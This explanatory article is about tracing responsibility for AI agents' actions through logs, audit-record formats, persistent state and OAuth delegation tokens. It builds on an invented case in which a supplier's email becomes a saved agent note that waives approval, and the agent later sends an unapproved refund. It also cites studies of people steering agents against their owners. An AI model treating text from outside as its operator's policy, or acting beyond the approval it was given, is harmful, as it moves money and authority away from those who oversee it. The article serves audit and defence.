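# Attributing the Actions of AI Agents: Logs, Records of Human Steering and Persistent State

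## What it means to say who caused an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can use tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, update records and move money. When an agent does something that matters, people usually ask who or what caused it: a person's instruction, a setting, a note the agent saved last week, an email it read, or the model itself. Attribution means establishing which people, inputs and components produced the action. As in accident investigation, this depends heavily on what people chose to record beforehand.

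In an invented case, a wholesaler uses an agent to handle returned goods. On 1 June an employee, Alice, tells it to clear each day's returns. The same day the agent reads an email from a supplier and saves the note "refunds under $500 need no approval". On 12 June at 03:12 a scheduled run starts with nobody present, and the agent refunds $480 to the wrong account.

One could plausibly say that Alice, the supplier, the wholesaler or "the AI" caused the refund. The steps that led to the refund help explain why.

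### The agent loop

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model coupled with a harness, the software around it. The model reads text and proposes actions. The harness controls what text the model receives, carries out the proposed actions, stores data and checks the results.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, begins by assembling the context, meaning all the text the model receives for one step. The context includes a system message, the list of available tools, general instructions, a description of which files the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and a note about the computer it is working on, followed by what the user typed. Different parties write these layers. OpenAI's server controls the system message, the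 Codex software supplies default instructions, and a configuration file on the user's machine can replace those defaults or add to them.

The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as a command to run. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness executes the call, appends the output to the context and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without making another tool call. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

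Codex sends the whole history again with every request, because the model keeps nothing between calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a textbook, describes a language model as a function from text to text, with no persistent state and no awareness of time. Training gives the model lasting tendencies, but those stay the same from call to call until the provider changes the model. Anything else that carries over from one step to the next, or from 1 June to 12 June, does so because the harness stored it and put it back. This stored material is usually called persistent state.

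This is good news for an investigator. An influence from last week has to pass through stored data, and somebody can keep a copy of stored data. But the copy has to be of the right thing. The context has a maximum length $C$, and Roitman writes the constraint as

$$C \ge S + M + T + H + R$$

where $S$ is the system prompt, $M$ the retrieved memory, $T$ the tool definitions, $H$ the history and $R$ the room reserved for the model's output. $H$ keeps growing while $C$ stays fixed, so sooner or later the harness has to shorten something. Codex swaps a long history for a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted and opaque to the user. Some model interfaces, Roitman warns, silently drop text from the beginning or middle of an overlong input. So if Alice had also typed "check with me about anything unusual" on 1 June, finding that sentence in the conversation history would not prove that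 the model received it on 12 June. The evidence that counts is the context at 03:12.

At that minute, a timer triggered the harness. The harness combined Alice's standing instruction, the saved note, the day's returns and the settings of the operator (whoever sets up and runs the agent, here the wholesaler). The model proposed a refund with an amount and an account number, and the harness sent the money.

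### Cause, authority and answerability

"Who did it?" combines three questions: which inputs and components caused the action, on whose authority the agent acted, and who should be held accountable for the result. These questions have different answers in the refund case.

Under the familiar legal "but for" test, something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Far too many things pass this test. There would have been no run if Alice's instruction, the timer or the refund tool had been missing, so all three pass. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, call the remaining problem cause selection, the choice of which contributing factors to single out as the actual causes.

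The choice depends on what needs explaining. The refund went out without approval, and it went to the wrong account. The note may well explain the missing approval, but it doesn't explain the account number, which must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a returns form, a database lookup or a copying error by the model. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) builds this observation into its method. In its example, an airline's agent cancels a booking. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain the decision to cancel, while the booking number comes from the customer's original request. An investigator who looks for a single cause of the cancellation will find only one of these explanations.

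Liu and colleagues therefore ask a specific question about each action and look for the step where the relevant basis first took effect, along with the later steps that carried it forward. Even with the history and a precise question, their best system picked the right source 64.5% of the time, against 60.4% for the strongest general-purpose model they compared it with. An automated answer is therefore a lead that an investigator still has to check before treating it as a finding.

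Causing an agent's action is different from having the authority to direct it. The wholesaler is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. It gave Alice some authority over returns, and Alice passed a task to the agent. The supplier is not part of that delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which authority passes. It therefore had no authority to set the wholesaler's approval rules, even though its email led to the missing approval. If the wholesaler's finance director had written the same sentence, the causes would have been nearly the same, but the refund would have been an authorised one that went astray.

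Answerability is a separate question. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's view that accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, which depends on who owes an account, to whom, for which conduct and with what consequences. The wholesaler may owe an account to the customer who never received the $480, and Alice may owe her manager one for something much narrower. The paper treats authority as separate from all such relationships, since a person can have authority but very little information, or be blamed for a process they had no power to redesign. It also cites Madeleine Clare Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", in which the visible human gets the blame while effective control is elsewhere. Alice could easily become one, because her name is on the instruction and she may never have seen the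 note.

Causing harm is also different from being at fault. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing systems made of several agents, states that "causation alone is not culpability". It borrows four elements from the law of negligence and reports them separately for each principal: whether the principal had a duty, whether they breached it, whether the breach caused the outcome, and what the harm was. Suppose the wholesaler's IT staff should have reviewed the agent's email access in May and forgot. They breached a duty, but if the review would have left the access unchanged, the breach did not cause the refund. AUDITA would report both findings, which a report that can name only one culprit cannot do.

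Establishing who caused an agent's action does not settle who should pay or apologise for it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents case studies in which people steered agents into acting against the agents' owners. It asks whether responsibility lies with the agent that executed a request or with the developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer's command line, and leaves the question open as a "central unresolved challenge". The law has its own rules on responsibility, but anyone arguing about it first needs the facts about causes and authority.

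### The candidate causes and their records

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, treat an agent's run as an ordered list of components. They count every component before the action as a possible cause, whether it is a user message, a system instruction, retrieved memory, a tool result or one of the agent's own earlier responses. They annotated more than 1,300 runs, giving each exactly one primary cause. For some of the runs that ended in unsafe actions, they also marked a chain of components that passed the influence along. They chose this format because a flat list of causes would not distinguish the component that mattered most from those that only passed its influence along. The format always requires a single primary cause, so it suits benchmark scoring better than it suits the refund, which had two separate faults.

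For practical purposes there are six kinds of candidate, and each leaves a different trace.

| Candidate cause | In the refund case | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A user's instruction | Alice's order to clear each day's returns | The stored prompt, with its sender and time |
| Operator configuration | The timer, the refund tool, the lack of an enforced approval step | Dated versions of settings, permissions and schedules |
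| Persistent state | The note about refunds under $500 | The note's history: the run that wrote it and every run that loaded it |
| Text from outside | The supplier's email | The email as the model received it, with its origin |
| Another agent | None known, though a supplier's agent could have written the email | Messages between agents, with a shared identifier linking the runs |
| The model's disposition | A tendency to take a supplier's remark for company policy | The model version and its settings, plus repeated runs on the same context |

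One candidate cause can turn into another. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) sorts influences on agents into those that come through memory and those that come through tools. The supplier's sentence belongs to both groups, because it reached the model as the output of an email tool on 1 June and was a memory by 12 June. Someone who reads only the transcript of the second run (the ordered record of its inputs, outputs and tool calls) will find a rule in the agent's own notes and may conclude that the agent made it up. Only the transcript of 1 June, or a record of where the note came from, would show that the rule came from the supplier.

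The operator's configuration is easy to overlook because it often contributes to an action by lacking a check. A saved note can sway the model, but it cannot override a check that the harness enforces in code. If the harness had held every refund until a person clicked "approve", the note would have made no difference. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes enforced checks before, during and after each action, with a trace of which rules applied and what the harness did about them. In the refund case, this trace would show whether a check failed or nobody had set one up.

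Finding who caused an action is harder when a request passes through several agents, each with its own logs. Roitman argues that tracing harm to a particular agent or decision is intractable unless the request carries an identifier from the start through every agent and tool.

The model's disposition is the hardest cause to establish because logs don't record it. For this reason, Liu and colleagues limit their claims to the visible history and leave out the model's internal computation. An investigator can still give the same model the same context fifty times, count how often it saves the note, and then repeat the test with other models. If nearly every model saves it, the email and the set-up explain most of what happened, but if only this one does, its disposition deserves more attention. Every action of an agent passes through a model, so "the model chose to" is always true in a thin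 sense, and it becomes informative only with a comparison of this kind.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

"The agent did it alone" can sound like a seventh candidate. It is really a bundle of claims about what people did not do.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels run from a user who drives all the work to one who only observes. They distinguish autonomy from capability, since a very capable agent may have to ask before every action. They also distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, since a program that can only use a calculator has little agency but may run unsupervised all day. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out similar levels for what an organisation allows. At its third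 level, people supervise the agent and can interrupt it and reverse its actions. At the fourth, they set goals and limits in advance and no longer watch it.

Ladders like these help a designer decide how much autonomy to give an agent. They are less useful after an incident, because each level combines several kinds of control that can vary independently. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Approval and interruption also vary separately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run with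 no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while the share passes 40% among the most experienced. Yet experienced users also interrupt more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. It is therefore unclear whether they grant more autonomy or less, since they approve less in advance but intervene more often once the work is under way.

So it is better to ask separately who set the goal, who chose the steps, who approved them and who could have stopped them. In the refund case, Alice set the goal eleven days earlier, and the model chose the steps, including the account. Nobody approved the payment, apparently because of a note that originated with a supplier. Nobody was there to stop it at 03:12, although the wholesaler could have switched off the schedule on any of the preceding days. The model therefore acted alone in choosing the steps, but not in setting the goal. Whether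 it was also alone in the sense that nobody could have stopped it depends on whether one means that night or that week.

In stories that Carro and Lagnado tested, people's judgments of who caused a harm depended mainly on who chose the means, and who set the goal made almost no difference. About 160 participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts, and rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI each caused the losses. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI 62. When the user had only asked for money and the AI picked the method, the AI scored about 80 and the user 51. When the AI set the goal as well, its score was 78. In a further experiment, the human and the AI swapped roles, and participants judged the human to be more of a cause even when both did the same thing. Investigators who rely on common sense are likely to show both tendencies.

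Evidence about autonomy is also weakest for unattended runs, where it is most tempting to say that the agent acted on its own. The figures on planning and execution come from interactive sessions, with a person at the keyboard. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity and which would include the 03:12 run. For its study of autonomy, Anthropic did sample individual tool calls from other companies' agents and had Claude score their independence from 1 to 10. Among the highest scorers, at 8.0, were routine system checks triggered by a heartbeat, a timer that wakes an agent at set intervals without a human prompt. But Anthropic could not reliably link those calls into sessions, and it points out that an agent that looks autonomous to the model provider may have human review downstream that the provider can't see.

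## Choosing what to log: events, fields and the emerging standards

The choice of what to log determines which questions investigators can answer later. They can do little with the record of a single tool call unless it is linked to its run, the text the model had read and the person whose authority the agent used. The harness can easily record these links while the agent is working. If it doesn't, investigators have to guess at them from timestamps.

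The events worth recording include the start and end of a run, each call to the model, each tool call and its result, each note the agent saves or loads, each approval or refusal, and each configuration change. Each event's record needs about a dozen fields.

### The record of the 03:12 refund

Here is a usable record of the refund, with invented values.

| Field | Value | Use in an investigation |
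|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 0612-A, step 9 | Groups the refund with everything else in the run |
| Parent step | Step 8, the model response that proposed the refund | Leads back to where the proposal came from |
| Time | 12 June, 03:12:09 UTC | Allows comparison with the bank's and the refund service's records |
| Agent version | Returns agent 4.2 | Identifies the harness code |
| Model version | The provider's dated identifier for the model | Allows repeated runs on the same model |
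| Configuration version | Configuration 17 | Leads to the permissions and checks in force that night |
| Trigger | Daily timer, no user present | Separates a scheduled run from a direct request |
| Input | Pointer to the stored context for step 8 | Gives the exact text the model received, including the note |
| Tool and parameters | Refund tool: $480, account ending 4471, return 2093 | Shows what the agent requested |
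| Authority used | The wholesaler's refund credential, under Alice's instruction of 1 June, with no approval attached | Separates permission from mere ability |
| Result | "Accepted", with a payment reference | Shows what the refund service returned |
| Outcome | Completed; a later record adds "wrong account" | Shows what the action turned out to do |

Result and outcome differ in this case, though they look like duplicates. The refund service correctly reported that it had accepted the payment, but nobody knew at 03:12 that the money had gone to the wrong account. When the wholesaler finds out, it should add a linked record and leave the original unchanged, because investigators also need to know what the system had registered that night.

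An ordinary log of the refund service might contain only the line "12 June 03:12:09, refund service: success". That line shows that a request arrived and the service processed it. It leaves out which run sent the request, what started that run, which account received the money, whose authority the agent used, whether anyone approved the payment and what the model had read beforehand. If Alice also had access to the refund service, the line would not rule out that she sent the money herself.

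The fuller record doesn't explain the refund by itself either, but an investigator can use it to find the relevant inputs. The input pointer leads to the context, which contains the note about refunds under $500. A record of the note's creation leads to the run of 1 June, whose context contains the supplier's email. The account number needs a separate search. If it appears somewhere in the stored context, the investigator can examine that text next; otherwise, the model or the harness introduced it.

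### What the formats can express

Many companies invent their own field names, which works until a request crosses into another company's systems or an outside investigator has to read the logs. Several groups are trying to define common formats, which differ mainly in the links they can express.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many companies already use to monitor software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end, an identifier and usually the identifier of a parent span. Spans with the same trace identifier form a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* add one for each model call. The 03:12 run would become a tree with the agent's invocation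 at the top and the model calls and the refund beneath it.

This covers steps, times, tools and models well, but authority badly. The standard fields for an agent's identifier, name and version establish which software ran, but as TinyFish, a technology company, points out, an auditor also wants to know who authorised it to act and within what limits. An operator can add fields for this, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret them. Capturing content is also opt-in, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, a course page. A wholesaler that kept the defaults might therefore have a tree of the whole run without the note or the account number.

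The names are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry advises that software built on version 1.36 or earlier keep the old names by default and offer the new ones as an option, so two agents in one company may describe the same call differently. The project has since moved the conventions to their own repository. They still had "Development" status in August 2026, when the software vendor TrueFoundry described them as an emerging vocabulary and not yet a finished schema. Anyone who uses the conventions should log their version along with the data.

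W3C PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, focuses on the history of things, whereas OpenTelemetry focuses on the timing of operations. PROV uses named relations to connect entities (such as an email or a note), activities (such as a run) and agents, its term for any person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. In the refund case, the run of 1 June generated the note, the note was derived from the supplier's email, the run of 12 June used the note, and the AI agent acted on behalf of the wholesaler. One query can follow these relations across both runs, from the refund back to the supplier. The same is possible in OpenTelemetry only if someone adds a link between the two traces.

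PROV has no built-in terms for a prompt, a model call, a permission or a refusal, so an extension for AI agents has to define them as subtypes of PROV's general terms. A harness can observe that an email was in the context when the model wrote a note, but recording that the note "was derived from" the email requires an inference. Storing that inference as an observation hides the step an investigator most needs to check.

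Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, deal specifically with agents. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which means that no IETF working group has adopted them. Such drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record with twelve mandatory fields. They cover the record's identifier, time, agent, agent version, session, type of action, details, outcome, level of identity checking, parent record, phase, and a fingerprint of the previous record, which lets a checker detect later changes. The type of action is one of seven: a tool call, a tool response, a decision, a delegation, an escalation, an error or a change in the agent's running state. The model's identifier is optional. The first record of a session should contain a fingerprint of the configuration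 and can also state whether a schedule or a person started the run.

The phase is probably the most useful of these for attribution. It shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. A log entry written after a payment cannot prove that anyone checked the payment first. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif requires a record of the decision to allow any action that moves money, written before the action, and expects another afterwards with the result. If the wholesaler had done this, the earlier record could have named the policy that allowed the refund. But a blank policy field would prove little, because the field is optional.

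The format could settle little of the refund case, as Sharif's worked example of a £500 payment shows. The payment tool's parameters appear only as a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the data, so the trail does not contain the payee. No field names the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent paid. The parent field always points to the previous record in the session, which gives the order of events but not their causes. The example also contains an error, because one record is marked as written before a sanctions check but includes the number of milliseconds the check took. This matters a little because the software that writes a record also declares its phase, and an investigator can catch a false declaration only by comparing it with other information.

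Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) write in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that traditional logs typically record that a payment took place without linking it to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the task was passed along, which is also the problem with the refund service's log. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents didn't follow the request.

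Their architecture has four types of record:

- Interaction records hold prompts, instructions, approvals and refusals, such as Alice's order of 1 June.
- Action records describe a tool or service call at the point where it took effect, such as the refund.
- Delegation records state who passed authority to whom, for what and with which limits.
- Authorisation transition records describe each change in what the agent may do, including new grants, approvals, revocations and expiry.

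All four share a trace identifier. In the sample action record, the parent field points to the interaction that motivated the action, which is much closer to what an investigator means by a parent than the previous line in a log. Other fields name the agent, the user it acted for and the chain of delegation between them. The access token that the agent presents to a service can carry the same identifiers, so that investigators can match the service's records to the agent's.

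The transition records would be especially helpful in the refund case. Reading them in order shows the agent's actual permissions at any moment. Between 1 June and 12 June, they would contain no change to the approval rules. If the wholesaler had recorded an approval rule, comparing the records with the saved note would show that the agent was working from a false statement of the rules.

The scheme handles a saved note less well. Writing the note could count as an action on a file, but the sample format gives the refund only one parent, which would most naturally be Alice's instruction, so nothing would link the refund to the note. Kühlewind and Birkholz also list problems they do not claim to solve, including a service that refuses to record what happened and an operator who colludes with everyone else involved. Their field names are placeholders, and they list the record formats as future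 work.

| Format | Links it expresses well | Missing for the refund case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | Steps within one run | Standard fields for who authorised the run | In development, with names still changing |
| W3C PROV | From a result back to the data behind it | Built-in terms for permission and approval | W3C standard since 2013 |
| *Agent Audit Trail* | The order of records, and whether each preceded its action | A readable payee, and the party the agent acted for | Individual proposal, second version of 19 August 2026 |
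| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Intent, delegation, authorisation and execution | A link from a saved note to a later action | Individual proposal, second version of 7 September 2026 |

For now, the practical choice is probably to log the steps with OpenTelemetry, because tools for it exist, and to add fields for authority, trigger, configuration and the notes in use. An operator can map those fields to a standard later but cannot fill them in for past runs.

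### The ISO/IEC standard on AI system logging

ISO and IEC are working on a more general standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging in all AI systems. National members voted on a draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (June 2026) that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed it as under development in July. Sharif presents *Agent Audit Trail* as supporting ISO/IEC 24970 but describes the standard as a 2023 text on life cycle processes, so the claim of support deserves little weight.

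VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, explains that the 2025 draft imposes no fixed schema, though an annex offers a sample data structure. The draft groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The contents list in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition of that draft, includes triggers such as software errors, outlying inputs, possible attacks, user requests, unwanted bias and model drift. It has no heading for a tool call, a delegation or a saved note. The 03:12 refund involved no user request that night, and the software detected no error, so an operator who logged only the triggers in the contents list could miss it.

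The companion European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has been out for comment since 28 May 2026 and relies on the ISO/IEC text. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so the missing approval is itself an event. A harness can log it only if somebody has configured the harness to expect an approval, for example by listing it as a required step for every refund. The draft's definition of traceability is narrower and concerns whether an authority or provider can verify that a system worked as the version on the market should and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without showing where the note came from.

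### How much to record

An operator also has to decide whether to log the full text the model received or only a hash of it. A hash lets an investigator confirm that a surviving copy matches the original, but the investigator can't recover the text from the hash. Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit records to protect privacy, and requires operators who keep them to use a separate system with its own access controls. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise want tool outputs to be available by hash, with the content held elsewhere.

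This is sensible, but it makes the investigation depend on the separate store. If the wholesaler deletes stored content after seven days, the text of the supplier's email will be gone from the agent's records by 12 June. The mail server may still have a copy, but its hash will match the logged one only if the email tool passed the message to the model unchanged. Full text is far more useful for attribution than a hash, and an operator that keeps only hashes won't be able to answer most questions about why the agent acted as it did.

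Full text sounds expensive because an agent such as Codex sends its whole history again at every step. If each step adds $k$ bytes to the context, then storing a complete copy at each of $n$ steps takes

$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

bytes, whereas storing only the additions takes $kn$. For a run of 200 steps that each add 4 kilobytes, the totals are about 80 megabytes and 0.8 megabytes. The cheap method works as long as the harness only appends. When the harness shortens the history, it has to save a fresh full copy, or the investigator will reconstruct a context that the model never received. A hash of the complete context at each step costs almost nothing and shows whether the reconstruction is right.

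There are few published figures on how much storage and time the records take. Sharif puts a record at 500 to 800 bytes with only the mandatory fields and 800 to 2,000 with optional ones, so an agent that produces 10,000 records a day needs roughly 4 to 7 gigabytes a year. Signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, and getting a timestamp from an outside authority takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. Sharif says these timings are for "commodity hardware" but gives no method, so they are rough guides at best. In the £500 example, which has six records and lasts 1.21 seconds, signing every record would add about 12 milliseconds, while getting an outside timestamp for each could double the total time. The draft recommends requesting timestamps in batches, presumably for this reason.

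Another way to save money is to log only side effects, meaning actions that change something outside the run. This would keep the refund but lose the supplier's email, since reading an email changes nothing. It might also lose the note, depending on whether the operator counts the agent's own memory as outside the run. Sampling can also lose evidence. Monitoring systems often keep a random fraction of traces, which is fine for measuring average speed. But if the wholesaler kept one run in ten, it would have a one in a hundred chance of keeping both the 1 June and 12 June runs. A better way to save money is to keep a small record of every step and use most of the storage for text that enters from outside, notes and actions with effects.

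International guidance now tends to favour extensive logging. In May 2026 researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on safety priorities and ways to manage the risks of agents. Under their guidance on auditability, published that July, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. The guidance recommends that developers capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, and give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. The traces should cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

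An ordinary harness can record most of that list, but not the influence of retrieved information, at least not directly. It can record that the note was in the context and store whatever reasoning the model wrote down. Whether the note changed what the agent did is a question for later analysis. A log field called "influence" would hold somebody's estimate and should be labeled as one.

### Where to capture it

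The harness is the natural place to record an agent's run because it assembles the context and receives every response. It can also log proposals that never became actions, such as a refund that a check blocked. Claude Code, for example, can already emit OpenTelemetry data that includes the conversation, the model and the tool name, as documented by Honeycomb, a monitoring company. But the harness can log only what it sent and what came back, not what a refund service did with a request it received.

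The service can record the request that actually arrived, however the agent describes it, but not why the agent sent it. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each party to record its own behaviour, and tools and services to log what they observe at the boundary, so that nobody has to rely on a single record. Sharif recommends using a gateway between the agent and its tools as an independent recorder, but only once an outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity. Agents with weaker identity checks may keep their own logs, although these are the agents for which an investigator most needs an independent record.

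The Singapore guidance divides the work by role. Developers build the logging, and the businesses that deploy agents adapt it to their setting, protect the logs and watch them for problems. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their logs consistent. The wholesaler deploys its agent, so if the developer had provided an option to log the account number and the wholesaler had left it off, under the guidance the wholesaler could not simply blame the developer for the omission.

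Logging the refund in both the harness and the refund service, with the same run identifier, would add perhaps two kilobytes to the wholesaler's logs and would help locate the source of the wrong account number. If the harness recorded one account number and the refund service another, the fault lies somewhere between them, and the model didn't cause it. If both recorded the same wrong number, the error occurred before the harness sent the request, and the investigator can go back to the context for step 8.

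## Linking each action to a person: agent identity and delegated authority

The refund service can log only the identity that arrives with a request. If Alice had given the returns agent her own login, the service's log would contain a line such as "12 June 03:12:09, alice, refund $480, accepted". The line would be the same if Alice had sent the money herself, so her manager might reasonably take it as proof that she did.

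Services often log agents' calls in this way, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login. The usual remedy is to give the agent its own identity and to include in every request both the agent's name and the name of the person whose authority it is using.

### Two names in one token

Many online services control access with OAuth, a standard under which a program presents a token instead of a password. A token is a short piece of data, usually signed by the login service that issued it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth so that a program can trade one token for another, and it distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent uses a refund service on Alice's behalf under impersonation, its token identifies only Alice, so the service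 cannot distinguish the agent from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both.

For the refund, delegation would work like this:

1. The harness holds one token that represents Alice (the subject token) and another that identifies the agent (the actor token).
2. It sends both to the wholesaler's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and names the service it wants to call and the permission it needs.
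3. The server checks both tokens. Alice's token may contain a "may_act" field that lists who is allowed to act for her.
4. The server issues a new token for the refund service, with a short lifetime.
5. The agent presents the new token along with its request, and the refund service logs the names in it.

With invented values, the contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "wholesaler-login",
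  "aud": "refund-service",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "returns-agent" },
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "exp": 1781234220
}
```

Each field is called a claim. The issuer ("iss") is the wholesaler's authorisation server and the audience ("aud") is the service that should accept the token. The subject ("sub") is Alice, and the actor ("act") is the agent. The scope is what the token permits, and the last number is the expiry time, 03:17 on 12 June 2026, in seconds since 1970. The refund service can now write a better log line:

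```
12 June 03:12:09 UTC  refund $480 to account ending 4471
for=alice  by=returns-agent  scope=refund:create  result=accepted
```

A system can use token exchange and still not produce this line. The actor token is optional, and a request without one can only produce an impersonation token. Even when the harness sends both tokens, the authorisation server decides whether to put both names in the token it issues. An investigator who is told that a company uses token exchange should therefore ask to see a token and check whether it contains both names.

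The name in the "act" claim also has to be traceable to a specific run and to a developer or company. "Returns-agent" covers every run of every version, so the log still needs the run identifier and the agent version. South points out that some tool servers let any program register itself and receive an identifier without linking it to a developer or company. Such an identifier can be unique without showing who is responsible for the program. Companies can identify programs more reliably inside their own systems with SPIFFE, a standard for issuing them short-lived, verifiable identities. But SPIFFE relies on control of the machines the programs run on, which an outside company doesn't have.

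There is also no standard way to state what kind of actor the agent is. The Internet-Draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications do not classify actors by type or represent them consistently across kinds of token. The request to the refund service may therefore identify "returns-agent" as the sender without showing whether it is a language model or an ordinary script.

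### Chains of several agents

Suppose the wholesaler later splits the work. An orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task, reads the day's returns and passes each payment to a sub-agent, which calls the refund service. The orchestrator calls the sub-agent with a token that has Alice as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor. The sub-agent takes this token back to the authorisation server, adds proof of its own identity and asks for a token that the refund service will accept. The new token contains:

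```
"sub": "alice",
"act": {
  "sub": "payments-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "returns-orchestrator" }
}
```

An investigator reads the chain from the inside out, because the most deeply nested actor is the earliest and the outermost is the current one. Here, Alice authorised the orchestrator, which passed the task to the payments agent. The subject stays the same throughout the chain.

Under RFC 8693, a service that decides whether to allow a request must ignore the earlier actors, which are "informational only". The refund service may refuse the payments agent, but not because it distrusts the orchestrator. The nested names are mainly useful later, to people reading logs. No access decision will fail because a nested name is missing, so the omission can easily go unnoticed until somebody needs the chain.

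Names sometimes go missing from the chain of actors recorded in a token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving, extending or validating a chain over several exchanges, so each company has to invent its own. Their Internet-Draft, which expires on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it, would give the whole workflow one stable identifier and offer two grades of evidence. In the weaker grade, everyone trusts the authorisation server to report the complete chain. In the stronger one, each agent signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a running fingerprint of all the steps. An auditor can then check that the orchestrator took part, provided somebody kept the proofs.

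The draft also lets a company limit how much of the chain each recipient sees, because a full list of actors can reveal confidential business relationships. A bank might see only the agent that called it. This is reasonable for privacy, but the bank's log won't show the earlier agents, so an investigator will have to consult the authorisation server to find them.

Each agent in the chain should pass on fewer permissions than it has. The orchestrator may need to read returns, create refunds and write to customers, but the payments agent only needs to create refunds. With token exchange, the orchestrator or sub-agent asks the authorisation server for a narrower token at each step. South also describes token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, that let the holder add restrictions without contacting the server. These are faster, but the server no longer receives a request at each step, and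 a token is hard to cancel once several agents have narrowed it and passed it on.

### Where the link to a person breaks

A service account is one that a company creates for software. When several programs share the account, its name in a log doesn't identify which program acted or which person it acted for. If the returns agent, a stock-keeping agent and an old nightly script all log in as "ops-service", the refund service's log shows only that one of the three requested a refund. The harness may still have the full record, but investigators can't confirm it from the service's own log.

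The link to a person can also be lost between the tool server and the service behind it. Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. South notes that MCP covers how an agent proves its identity to the tool server but not yet how that server proves its identity to the service, so companies often write their own solution. If the service is old, a gateway may accept the token with both names and swap it for a simple key that the service understands. South recommends such gateways as a bridge, and they are often the only practical option. But the gateway's log is then the only record that connects Alice to the refund, so the gateway should pass on a request identifier that the service can log too.

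Long-lived credentials make it hard to tell who used them. A static API key works for anyone who has a copy until somebody changes it. If the wholesaler put such a key in a configuration file in March, a June log entry with that key shows only that somebody who had the key made the call. It was probably the agent, but it could have been a former contractor who kept a copy. Credentials that expire sooner reduce the number of possible callers. FAPI, an OpenID Foundation security profile for high-risk services such as bank transfers, goes further and requires tokens that work only for the program they were issued to.

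Long-lived tokens can also remain valid after the authority behind them has been withdrawn. If, on 8 June, the wholesaler had taken away Alice's right to issue refunds, tokens the agent had already obtained in her name might have kept working, because under RFC 8693 cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel those derived from it. The log on 12 June would then show a valid token from a person who no longer had the authority to give it.

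Scheduled runs are the hardest case, because Alice has no active session at 03:12 from which the agent could get a token. The wholesaler has roughly three options.

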